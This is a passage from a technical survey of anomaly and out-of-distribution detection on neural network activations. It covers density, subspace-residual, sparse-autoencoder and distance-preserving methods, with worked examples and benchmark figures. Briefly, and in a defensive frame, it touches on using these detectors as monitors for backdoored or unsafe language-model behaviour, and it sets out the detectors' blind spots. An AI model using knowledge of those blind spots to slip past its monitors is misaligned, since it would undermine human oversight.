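| Local density | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| Average density of the neighbours | 6.67 | 0.42 |
| Local outlier factor | 4.33 | 0.83 |

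A threshold of 2 now flags the anomaly and passes the normal point.

On real activations, the local comparison can make detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and contrastive training, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 40.1% for the local outlier factor and 11.1% for the plain neighbour distance. This may be because contrastive training had already made the classes about equally tight, leaving little unevenness to correct. The factor also gives a lower score to an anomaly whose nearest neighbours are themselves isolated. Researchers have nevertheless tried it on language models with backdoors.

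### When all distances look alike

Both scores depend on some points being much closer than others, which may not be true in high dimensions. The squared distance between two random points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is a sum of d independent terms, so the distance averages about √(2d), but its standard deviation stays near 1 however large d is. In 2,048 dimensions, nearly all distances are within a few units of 64. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives another example, with 50,000 points scattered evenly in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of them on average needs sides of length 0.9958, so it spans almost the full width of the larger one in every dimension.

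More data are little help. Ghosal and colleagues show that the error in the density gap between normal and anomalous regions is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac kN\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt k}.$$

For a fixed k, halving the first term takes 2^m times as many reference points. With 2,048 dimensions this is hopeless.

This problem is less severe in real activations, because their values are correlated and most of the variance lies in far fewer directions. But irrelevant directions still add noise to every distance. To reduce this noise, Ghosal and colleagues train the classifier so that each class score uses only the s features that contribute most to it. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, average FPR95 fell from 47.2% to 31.3%, and accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.6%.

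The gain is large, but it's not clear that lower dimension explains it. At test time the detector still measures distances between whole activations, so the benefit must come from how the training changes them. The method also requires retraining the network, which someone who only wants to monitor it often can't do.

### Normalising flows and the likelihood paradox

Instead of counting neighbours, an engineer can train a second neural network to estimate the density. A normalising flow is an invertible function f that turns normal activations into points from a standard Gaussian. The density of an activation then follows from the density at its destination:

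$$\log p(z) = \log p_{\text{Gauss}}(f(z)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for stretching, because if f spreads out the points around z, they were denser before the mapping than after it. The simplest flow subtracts the mean and rescales along the axes of the covariance matrix. Its log density is −D²/2 plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance. More flexible flows can also bend the space.

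A common design leaves half of the numbers unchanged and feeds them to a neural network, which computes a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The step is easy to invert because the scales and shifts can be recomputed from the unchanged half, and its stretching term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Many such steps in a row, with the numbers reshuffled in between, can represent complicated densities. Training adjusts the steps to maximize the average log density of the reference data.

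Flagging inputs with low density can miss anomalies, because a density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to the kind of data it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports this for a flow trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. Test images from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and images of house numbers averaged 2.389, where lower means more likely. Over the 3,072 numbers in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generative model had the same problem.

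The stretching term seemed to cause the paradox, since it was much higher for house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained flows that stretch all inputs equally, but the paradox remained. Their analysis of these flows attributes it to the means and variances of the two datasets. For example, suppose normal data come from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, and anomalies have the same mean but a quarter of the variance. Normal points have a squared distance of about 1,000 from the mean and anomalies about 250, so the anomalies have higher density under the normal data's distribution even though the two groups hardly overlap. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the paradox as strongest for data "simpler" than the training set. The paradox did not occur when a flow was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

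### Density depends on the coordinates

A better density model would not remove the difficulty. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density changes when we describe the same inputs with different numbers. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The point 0.9 has density 1.8 and the point 0.1 has density 0.2, so 0.1 looks more anomalous. If we record y = x⁴ instead, we lose no information, but the density becomes 1/(2x²). This is about 0.6 for the first point and 50 for the second, so the first now looks more anomalous. If we record y = x², every point has density 1, so density can't distinguish them.

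Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether an input is anomalous shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Mahalanobis distance partly satisfies this requirement. It stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates if we refit the mean and covariance, but it can change under a nonlinear one. The nearest-neighbour distance changes even if we rescale a single coordinate.

On the other side, Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if anomalies are spread uniformly. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best score is the ratio

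$$\frac{p_{\text{anomalous}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}.$$

If the numerator is constant, only the normal density matters. The two results are compatible, because anomalies that are uniform in x are not uniform in x⁴. Choosing coordinates for a density detector therefore implies an assumption about where anomalies lie. Sun and colleagues need a similar assumption to justify the neighbour score theoretically.

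### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

One fix is to estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio too, by training a second density model on broad background data. The anomaly score is then the log density under the background model minus the log density under the normal model. Features that both models capture, such as smooth patches in an image, should cancel. The relative Mahalanobis distance is this score with a Gaussian for each model, apart from a constant and a factor of two. The method works only to the extent that the background data resemble the anomalies the detector actually encounters.

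Another repair takes account of the hollow shell in which normal points lie. In 1,000 dimensions, a Gaussian's density at the mean is about e⁵⁰⁰ times its density in the shell, but there is so little volume near the mean that almost no samples fall there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore check whether an input's log density is close to the average for normal data. For a single input the score is

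$$S(x) = \left|\log p(x) - \overline{\log p}\right|,$$

where the bar denotes the average over normal data. Unusually high densities now count as anomalous too. For a Gaussian in d dimensions, S is half the absolute difference between the squared Mahalanobis distance and d, so the test also catches an activation sitting exactly on the mean.

The typicality test helps with the paradox but fails in other cases. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reproduces earlier image results for the typicality test and the likelihood ratio. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the typicality test scored an AUROC of 0.870 on house numbers but only 0.548 on CIFAR-100, whose images have densities in much the same range as CIFAR-10's. The likelihood ratio scored 0.064 on house numbers, far worse than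 guessing, and 0.520 on CIFAR-100. Le Lan and Dinh's objection also applies to the typicality test. In coordinates where the normal data are uniform, every point has exactly the average log density, so the test flags nothing.

### Learned densities of activations

A network's activations may be better coordinates for a density model than pixels, because they group images by content. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, tested this with diffusion models. These learn to remove noise from data, which gives the direction in which log density rises fastest at each noise level. These directions can be used to map an activation smoothly to a point in a Gaussian distribution, and adding up the stretching along the way gives the activation's density, as in a normalizing flow. A model trained on CIFAR-10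 pixels gave images of house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 images, but one trained on a classifier's activations correctly gave them lower density.

This works much better on some networks than on others. For one vision transformer with ImageNet as normal data, Ding and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 22.8%, compared with 39.2% for nearest neighbours. On five other classifiers, nearest neighbours did better. Järve and colleagues got a near-OOD AUROC of 0.873 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.522 on ImageNet-200, where a Gaussian that ignored correlations reached 0.709. They suspect their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. Flexible densities need more careful fitting than simple ones, and a poor fit can cancel the benefit of flexibility.

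The choice of detector also seems to matter less as networks improve. Barkley and colleagues compared a single Gaussian with a diffusion model that scores inputs by a local form of typicality. The score divides the squared steepness of the log density by its curvature, which gives about 1 for typical points of a standard Gaussian, and then checks whether the ratio is unusual for normal data. On ImageNet-200, the Gaussian's average AUROC was higher by 0.093 with a small image network and by 0.005 with a large one. In a test with film reviews as normal text, the Gaussian scored 0.939 and the diffusion model 0.764 on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 0.951 and 0.949 on one with 4 billion.

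The largest density model of language-model activations comes from Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026). In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, they trained diffusion models on a billion activations, each from a single token of web text, and produced samples that were hard to tell from real activations. They suggest that a high denoising error might flag unusual activations, but this has not yet been tested. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, warn that diffusion models may reconstruct OOD inputs as well as normal ones, or even better. They raised average AUROC by about 6 points over the strongest rival methods by also measuring the sensitivity of the denoiser's internal features. The reference set matters too, because a detector fitted to general web text would count harmful text as normal if such text is common on the web.

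## Distance from the principal subspace and reconstruction error

Normal activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so a large component in any other direction is suspicious. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the reference set varies most. A detector can subtract the part of an activation that lies along these directions and use the size of the remainder as its anomaly score.

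### The residual score

To prepare, the engineer computes the mean μ of the reference activations and their principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, in order of decreasing variance. The first k of these span the principal subspace. For a new activation z, the program then does the following:

1. Subtract the mean.
2. Project the result onto the principal subspace.
3. Subtract the projection and measure the length of what is left.

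If y_i = u_i·(z − μ) is the component along direction i, the score is

$$r(x) = \Big\lVert (z-\mu) - \sum_{i\le k} y_i u_i \Big\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i>k} y_i^2}.$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates, their mean is zero, and the only direction kept is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 5) has coordinate y₁ = 7 along this direction, so its projection is (4.2, 5.6). The residual is (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1, so the activation is at distance 1 from the subspace. The activation (6, 8) is at distance 0, although it is farther from the mean.

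The squared Mahalanobis distance has a similar form in these coordinates:

$$D^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where λ_i is the variance along direction i. Low-variance directions therefore count most. The residual score is cruder, because it ignores the first k directions and treats all the others equally. But it never divides by a tiny variance, so errors in estimating the smallest variances do it less harm.

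### Why low-variance directions reveal anomalies

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector mostly uses information the classifier hardly needs. Lee and colleagues had derived the detector from the classifier's softmax step, which suggested that it uses the same information as classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 512-dimensional activations, and split the principal directions into the first 9, which hold about 70% of the variance, and the other 503. They used each group on its own to classify CIFAR-10 images and to detect images of house numbers as out-of-distribution.

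| Directions used | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.9392 |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 0.8809 |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 0.9405 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 10%, so directions 10 to 512 contain little information about the class. Yet they detect house numbers just as well as all 512 do. House numbers vary more than normal images in these directions, and dividing by a small variance magnifies the difference.

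The accuracy and AUROC columns use slightly different directions, because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean before PCA only for detection. The difference hardly matters, since directions 10 to 512 still gave an AUROC of 0.9394 when they fitted a single Gaussian to all classes, without class means.

The result explains the early successes on far-OOD images better than it explains detection in general. Ren and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their near-OOD test, where the anomalies stood out mainly in high-variance directions. The first nine directions are also useful here, since using only those nine gives 0.8809.

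Combining the Mahalanobis distance with the classifier's confidence should help if the two use different information. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's softmax-based score to their single-Gaussian detector, tuned the combination on house numbers, and tested it on photographs of scenes. AUROC rose from 0.881 to 0.969 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.767 to 0.564 for one trained on CIFAR-100, so weights tuned on one kind of anomaly may not suit another.

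### How many directions to keep

If k is too small, the residual includes ordinary variation that hides the anomalies, but if k is too large, the subspace absorbs directions along which only anomalies have large components. *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding* (Sjögren and Trygg, 2021) chooses the smallest k that captures 99% of the variance. Its score, DIME, is the residual computed without centring, so the subspace passes through the origin.

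Of the shares tried, from 90% to 100%, 99% gave the best median result and 100% gave the worst. The result at 100% makes sense because a subspace that contains every direction reproduces every activation and leaves no residual.

DIME needs no class labels, so it also works on networks that aren't image classifiers. Sjögren and Trygg applied it to a network that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, with tweets as the anomalies. When scoring individual words, DIME detected the tweets reliably, while Mahalanobis distance in the full space failed completely. Across all their experiments, DIME beat the single-Gaussian Mahalanobis distance by an average of 0.055 in area under the precision-recall curve (precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

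### ViM: the residual as an extra class

The residual does not show which class an input resembles, or how strongly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, add this information by treating the residual as the logit (the number that softmax turns into a probability) of an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The virtual logit is

$$\ell_0 = \alpha\, r(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c \ell_c(x_i)}{\sum_i r(x_i)},$$

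where the sums run over training images. The constant α makes the virtual logit as large, on average, as the largest real one. ViM also measures activations from a different origin, chosen so that the logits need no constant terms. The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the extra class:

$$S(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0}+\sum_c e^{\ell_c}}.$$

For example, suppose α is 2 and one real logit is much larger than the others. If that logit is 10 and the residual is 3, the virtual logit is 6 and the score is about 0.02. Raising the residual to 6 raises the score to 0.88. If the residual stays at 3 but the largest logit falls to 5, which indicates a weaker match to the classifier's top class, the score is 0.73.

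The same ranking of inputs comes from

$$\alpha\, r(x) - \log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

The second term, including the minus sign, is the energy score, an earlier detector that uses only the logits. ViM therefore adds a scaled residual to the energy score. On BiT, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the combination outperformed both of its parts on average over four OOD datasets:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
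|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.785 | 79.7% |
| Residual | 0.841 | 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.866 | 53.3% |
| ViM | 0.909 | 41.5% |

On a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger dataset, ViM's lead over Mahalanobis distance almost vanished (0.962 against 0.960). The comparison also predates Mahalanobis++.

### NECO: the share inside the subspace

A residual of 1 means more for a short activation than for a long one. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, therefore measure the share of an activation's length that lies inside the principal subspace. If P projects onto that subspace and z is the activation, the share is

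$$\mathrm{NECO}(x) = \frac{\lVert Pz\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert} = \sqrt{1-\frac{r(x)^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}},$$

where r is the residual without centring. A low share is unusual, so the anomaly score is the negative of NECO. With a residual of 1, an activation of length 2 has a share of 0.866 and one of length 10 has a share of 0.995.

The theory behind NECO extends neural collapse to anomalies. Ben Ammar and colleagues observed that, late in training, the mean activation of an OOD dataset becomes nearly perpendicular to every class mean. They prove that, under ideal collapse, this OOD mean has a NECO value of zero. As they acknowledge, this implies little about individual anomalies. For example, if half the anomalies lie at (5, 0) and half at (−5, 0), their mean is zero even though each may lie entirely inside the principal subspace.

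For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the share by the largest logit, so NECO also combines subspace and class information. With ImageNet as normal data, average FPR95 on one vision transformer was 27.5% for NECO, 29.5% for ViM and 33.1% for the largest logit alone. On SwinV2, the corresponding figures were 59.2%, 69.8% and 67.2%. But on a small network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, NECO had an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.754 for the highest softmax probability.

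### GradPCA: a subspace of gradients

PCA can also be applied to gradients. An input's gradient lists how much the output would change if each of the network's parameters increased slightly. In well-trained classifiers, inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients, and inputs of different classes have nearly unrelated ones. With C classes, the gradients of normal inputs therefore lie close to a subspace of at most C dimensions. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses this subspace for detection.

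A full PCA of gradients would need a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. GradPCA avoids this by computing one mean gradient per class and finding the principal directions of these C means, which requires only a C × C matrix. For a new input with gradient g, the score is

$$S(x) = 1 - \frac{\lVert P(g-\bar g)\rVert}{\lVert g-\bar g\rVert},$$

where ḡ is the average of the class means and P projects onto their principal directions. (The original score is the fraction itself, for which higher means more normal.)

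Seleznova and colleagues also prove when a subspace detector can be certain. If normal data lie exactly in a subspace, any input with a component outside it cannot be normal, provided that the function from inputs to activations or gradients is continuous there. In practice the engineer has only an estimate of the covariance matrix. If the error of this estimate is at most ε and the smallest non-zero variance is λ_C, an input is certainly anomalous when

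$$\frac{\lVert Ph\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2} < 1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_C-\varepsilon},$$

where h is its activation or gradient. Once ε reaches a third of λ_C, the right-hand side is zero or less and the condition can never hold. The guarantee also works in one direction only, since an input inside the subspace may still be anomalous. And if normal data vary in every available direction, the detector can catch nothing.

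GradPCA was the most consistent method in the reported experiments, though not always the best. It had the highest average AUROC across six combinations of network and normal data. On an ImageNet classifier without large-scale pre-training, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.613 for nearest neighbours and 0.436 for Mahalanobis distance. However, it requires a gradient computation for every input, and it depends on the structure that training for classification creates, so it does not transfer directly to a language model.

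### Autoencoders

A flat subspace fits badly if normal activations lie on a curved surface. Suppose they form a circle in a plane. PCA must keep both directions of the plane, so every point in the plane has a residual of zero, including the centre, where there are no normal activations. A model that describes each point by its angle would reconstruct every activation as a point on the circle, so the centre would have an error equal to the radius.

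An autoencoder can learn such a model. It consists of an encoder E, which turns an activation into a code, and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

$$S(x) = \lVert z - D(E(z))\rVert^2$$

over the reference set, and the same error serves as the anomaly score for new inputs. If both parts are linear and the code has k numbers, the best solution projects onto the principal subspace, so the autoencoder reduces to PCA.

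A more flexible autoencoder can be a worse detector. Training penalises poor reconstruction of normal activations but does not reward poor reconstruction of anomalies. If the code has as many numbers as the activation, the autoencoder can copy its input, as PCA does when it keeps every direction, and every error is then near zero. A narrower code prevents exact copying, but the decoder may still extend a pattern correctly beyond the normal range. Javid and colleagues warn of a similar problem with diffusion models. An engineer who picks the autoencoder with the lowest error on held-out normal data may therefore pick one that also reconstructs anomalies well.

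Kernel PCA is a more limited non-linear method that passes activations through a fixed non-linear function and then applies PCA. In tests by Seleznova and colleagues, its AUROC was higher than that of ordinary PCA for a pre-trained CIFAR-100 network (0.954 against 0.926), but lower for the ImageNet classifier without large-scale pre-training (0.787 against 0.874).

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has a code with many more numbers, called features, than a typical autoencoder, but only a few of them are active for any one input. Researchers use these autoencoders to interpret networks because single features often correspond to recognisable concepts. The usual form is

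$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E z + b_E), \qquad \hat z = W_D f + b_D,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features. Some versions instead keep only the largest features and set the rest to zero. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of several language models, using about 206,000 last-token activations from safe text per model.

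The reconstruction error works as an anomaly score here too. If an unfamiliar input involves a concept that no feature represents, part of its activation is likely to remain unexplained. Another score counts the active features that were never active on the reference set:

$$S(x) = \#\{\,j : f_j(x)>0 \text{ and } f_j = 0 \text{ on every reference input}\,\}.$$

For this count, the autoencoder must be trained on broader data than the reference set. A feature that never activates on the training data isn't usefully trained, so its activation on later inputs means little. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses autoencoders trained on the base model, before fine-tuning, and fits detectors to the feature values on trusted data.

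Rare but harmless features cause false alarms. Suppose 1,000 features are each active on one normal input in 100,000, independently. A reference set of 10,000 inputs will contain no examples of about 900 of the features. Roughly 0.9% of new normal inputs will then activate a feature absent from the reference set.

Anomalies may also activate familiar features by unusual amounts. In a vision transformer, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, found that OOD images activate the main features of the class the network assigns them to, but more weakly and more evenly than normal images do. Their score compares the two patterns. Let P_i be the share of feature i in the input's total activation over the class's main features, and Q_i its share in the class average. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

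$$S(x) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

If a class's activation is normally split 90% to 10% between two features, an input with an equal split scores 0.51. An input with both features at half their usual strength scores 0, because their shares are unchanged. On the vision transformer, this score had an average FPR95 of 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 47.0% for ViM. On a Swin transformer, the relative Mahalanobis distance did better (41.4% against 44.0%).

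*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the angle between an input's features and the average features of its predicted class, and averages the result over several layers. On images with new content, the method's mean AUROC was 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best competing method. With a ResNet, the difference was only 0.896 to 0.893. Some of the advantage comes from using several layers, since a nearest-neighbour method also improved when it used them. A reviewer can also read descriptions of the active features to see what the network responded to in a flagged image.

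### The blind spot of the residual

An anomaly has no residual if it lies inside the principal subspace. This happens when it combines familiar directions in an unfamiliar way, or has an unfamiliar amount of one of them. Suppose each activation has three coordinates and normal inputs form two equal clusters, centred on (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0). Within each cluster, the standard deviation is 0.5 along the first two axes and 0.1 along the third. The principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, so the residual is the absolute value of the third coordinate.

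| Activation | What is unusual | Residual | D², one Gaussian | D², nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 0, 1) | a new direction | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| (6, 6, 0) | both directions at once | 0 | 72 | 144 |
| (12, 0, 0) | twice the usual amount | 0 | 76 | 144 |
| (3, 3, 0) | half of each | 0 | 0 | 72 |

About 99% of normal inputs have a residual below 0.26 and a D² below about 11 in either column. The residual therefore detects only the anomaly in the new direction. The single Gaussian misses (3, 3, 0), which is the overall mean. The distance to the nearest cluster detects all four anomalies, and the distance to the nearest neighbours does too if there are enough reference points. But if the engineer first divides activations by their length, (12, 0, 0) becomes identical to (6, 0, 0) and passes as normal.

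NECO's share is 1 for each of the last three activations, so without the logit it detects none of them. ViM may rate (12, 0, 0) as more normal than (6, 0, 0). If the weights for one class point along the first axis, doubling the activation raises that class's logit, which lowers the anomaly score.

One remedy is to add a score for position inside the subspace. Sjögren and Trygg tested a Mahalanobis distance restricted to the principal directions. This distance would flag (6, 6, 0) and (12, 0, 0) but not (3, 3, 0). Used alone, it did slightly worse than DIME on average, though the difference was not statistically significant.

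Real anomalies can have small residuals too. Of the four OOD datasets that Wang and colleagues used with BiT, iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, had the smallest average residual, 4.65 compared with 8.16 for images of textures. The residual score reached an AUROC of 0.977 on the textures but only 0.768 on iNaturalist. ViM raised the AUROC on iNaturalist to 0.893, but a detector that compares the classifier's output probabilities with the typical ones for each class reached 0.930.

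## Training networks to preserve distances

All the detectors so far take a network's activations as given. If the network computes the same activation for a strange input as for a normal one, no detector that uses only that activation can tell them apart. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues call this feature collapse and try to prevent it during training.

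### How features collapse

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero, and the class depends only on the sign of x₁. A network that keeps x₁ and discards x₂ can classify perfectly, but it gives the input (1, 1000) the same activation as (1, 0). Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a similar example to show that training for accuracy does not require the network to keep x₂. Whether discarding x₂ is a mistake depends on what it measures. A value of 1000 should probably raise an alarm if x₂ is a medical measurement, but it can be ignored if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet.

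The usual illustration is "two moons", a toy dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one per class. An ideal detector would treat points on the crescents as familiar and everything else as unfamiliar. But an ensemble of ordinary classifiers was uncertain only along the boundary between the classes, and confident about points far from both crescents. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares networks that classify the two moons equally well, even though one network's features have collapsed.

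Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrate feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network on two clusters of points, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it. The network squashed the plane almost onto a single line, and a point from an area with no training data landed on top of one of the classes.

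### Bounds on stretching and shrinking

To prevent collapse, we can require that distances between activations roughly follow distances between inputs. A network h is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x').$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because two different inputs can't share an activation. The upper bound stops tiny changes, such as pixel noise, from moving the activation far. The upper bound isn't enough alone, since a network that gives every input the same activation satisfies it.

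Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add the output of a branch g to their own input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the branch never stretches a distance by more than a factor α, called its Lipschitz constant. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \ge \lVert x-x'\rVert - \lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert \ge (1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The branch can therefore cancel at most a share α of the difference between two inputs, and if α is below 1, some of it must survive. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 1 + α. Over several blocks the factors multiply, so the bounds soon become very loose. With α = 0.9 they are:

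| Blocks | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.61 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 6.86 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |

The theorem allows ten blocks to shrink the distance between two inputs from one unit to a ten-billionth of a unit, which is collapse for any practical purpose. Real networks may not come near this limit. To guarantee that ten blocks preserve at least half of every distance, α would have to be about 0.067, and each block could then do little more than copy its input.

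### Spectral normalisation

Inside a branch, a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The most that W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Common activation functions such as ReLU don't increase distances, so a limit on the spectral norm also limits the layer. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, impose such a limit, c, at every training step:

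1. Estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose. Each round turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most.
2. If the estimate exceeds c, multiply W by c divided by the estimate.

Suppose W scales the first axis by 3 and the second by 1. A starting vector halfway between the axes gives an estimate of 2.24, which rises to 2.98 after one round and 3.00 after two. If c is 0.9, the program multiplies W by 0.3, so W then scales the two axes by 0.9 and 0.3.

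Real networks usually don't meet the conditions of the theorem. In their 2021 paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. A branch that can stretch distances threefold can also cancel its input completely, so the lower bound no longer holds. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so they limited those layers too. The steps that shrink an image inside the network still break the guarantee. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible when an activation has fewer dimensions than the input, and aim only for approximate preservation.

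### DUQ: distance to a centroid

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method in van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 paper, replaces the softmax step with distances to one centroid per class. For an activation z, the similarity to class c is

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c z - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where e_c is the centroid, n is the number of coordinates in it, W_c is a learned matrix and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Training raises the similarity to the correct class and lowers the others, while each centroid follows a moving average of its class's activations. The anomaly score is one minus the highest similarity.

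To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The two-sided penalty pushes the steepness of the summed similarities towards 1 from above and below, so the output must respond to some change in the input. On the two moons dataset, penalizing only steepness above 1 left the network confident far from the data. But the two-sided penalty doesn't guarantee a lower bound on how much the output responds to every change in the input. It acts only along the direction in which the sum changes fastest, so the network could still ignore changes in every other direction. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative.

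With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. An ordinary classifier scored 0.906, and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.933. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and each pass through the training data took 103 seconds instead of 27. The penalty made less difference with clothing images as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, where it raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955. The ensemble scored 0.861 on that test.

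### SNGP: a Gaussian process as the last layer

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), from Liu and colleagues, applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. A Gaussian process makes predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples, and it also gives a variance, which grows as the input moves away from them. SNGP passes the activation through a fixed set of random cosine functions to get a vector φ, and computes the variance as

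$$v = \varphi^\top\Big(\tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\varphi.$$

This is the two-class version. The sum runs over the training examples, p_i is the predicted probability for example i, and τ is a constant. The network then divides its logits by √(1 + πv/8) before applying softmax. If two classes have logits of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98 when v is 0 and 0.79 when v is 20. Distance from the training data therefore lowers the ordinary softmax confidence, so the method can use that confidence as its anomaly score.

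The cosine approximation can underestimate variance in regions without data. In a toy problem, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) found that SNGP's variance in such a region was large after training on 1,000 points but almost vanished after training on a million points from the same source. Their own method, DUE, avoids this by approximating the Gaussian process differently. In their tests, DUE distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for SNGP.

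### DDU: Gaussians after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, argue that a network with well-behaved activations doesn't need a special last layer. Their method, DDU, trains a softmax classifier with spectral normalisation and then fits a Gaussian to each class's activations. The anomaly score is the negative log density

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c),$$

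where π_c is the share of training inputs in class c. Unlike Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, DDU gives each class its own covariance. It also needs no altered pixels, combination of layers or example anomalies.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC for two sets of anomalies:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
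|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU matched the ensemble on house numbers while running only one network. Its advantage over SNGP almost disappeared on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD case. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers, DDU scored only 0.632 even with its best network, but softmax entropy did no better than guessing.

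### Does the constraint cause the gains?

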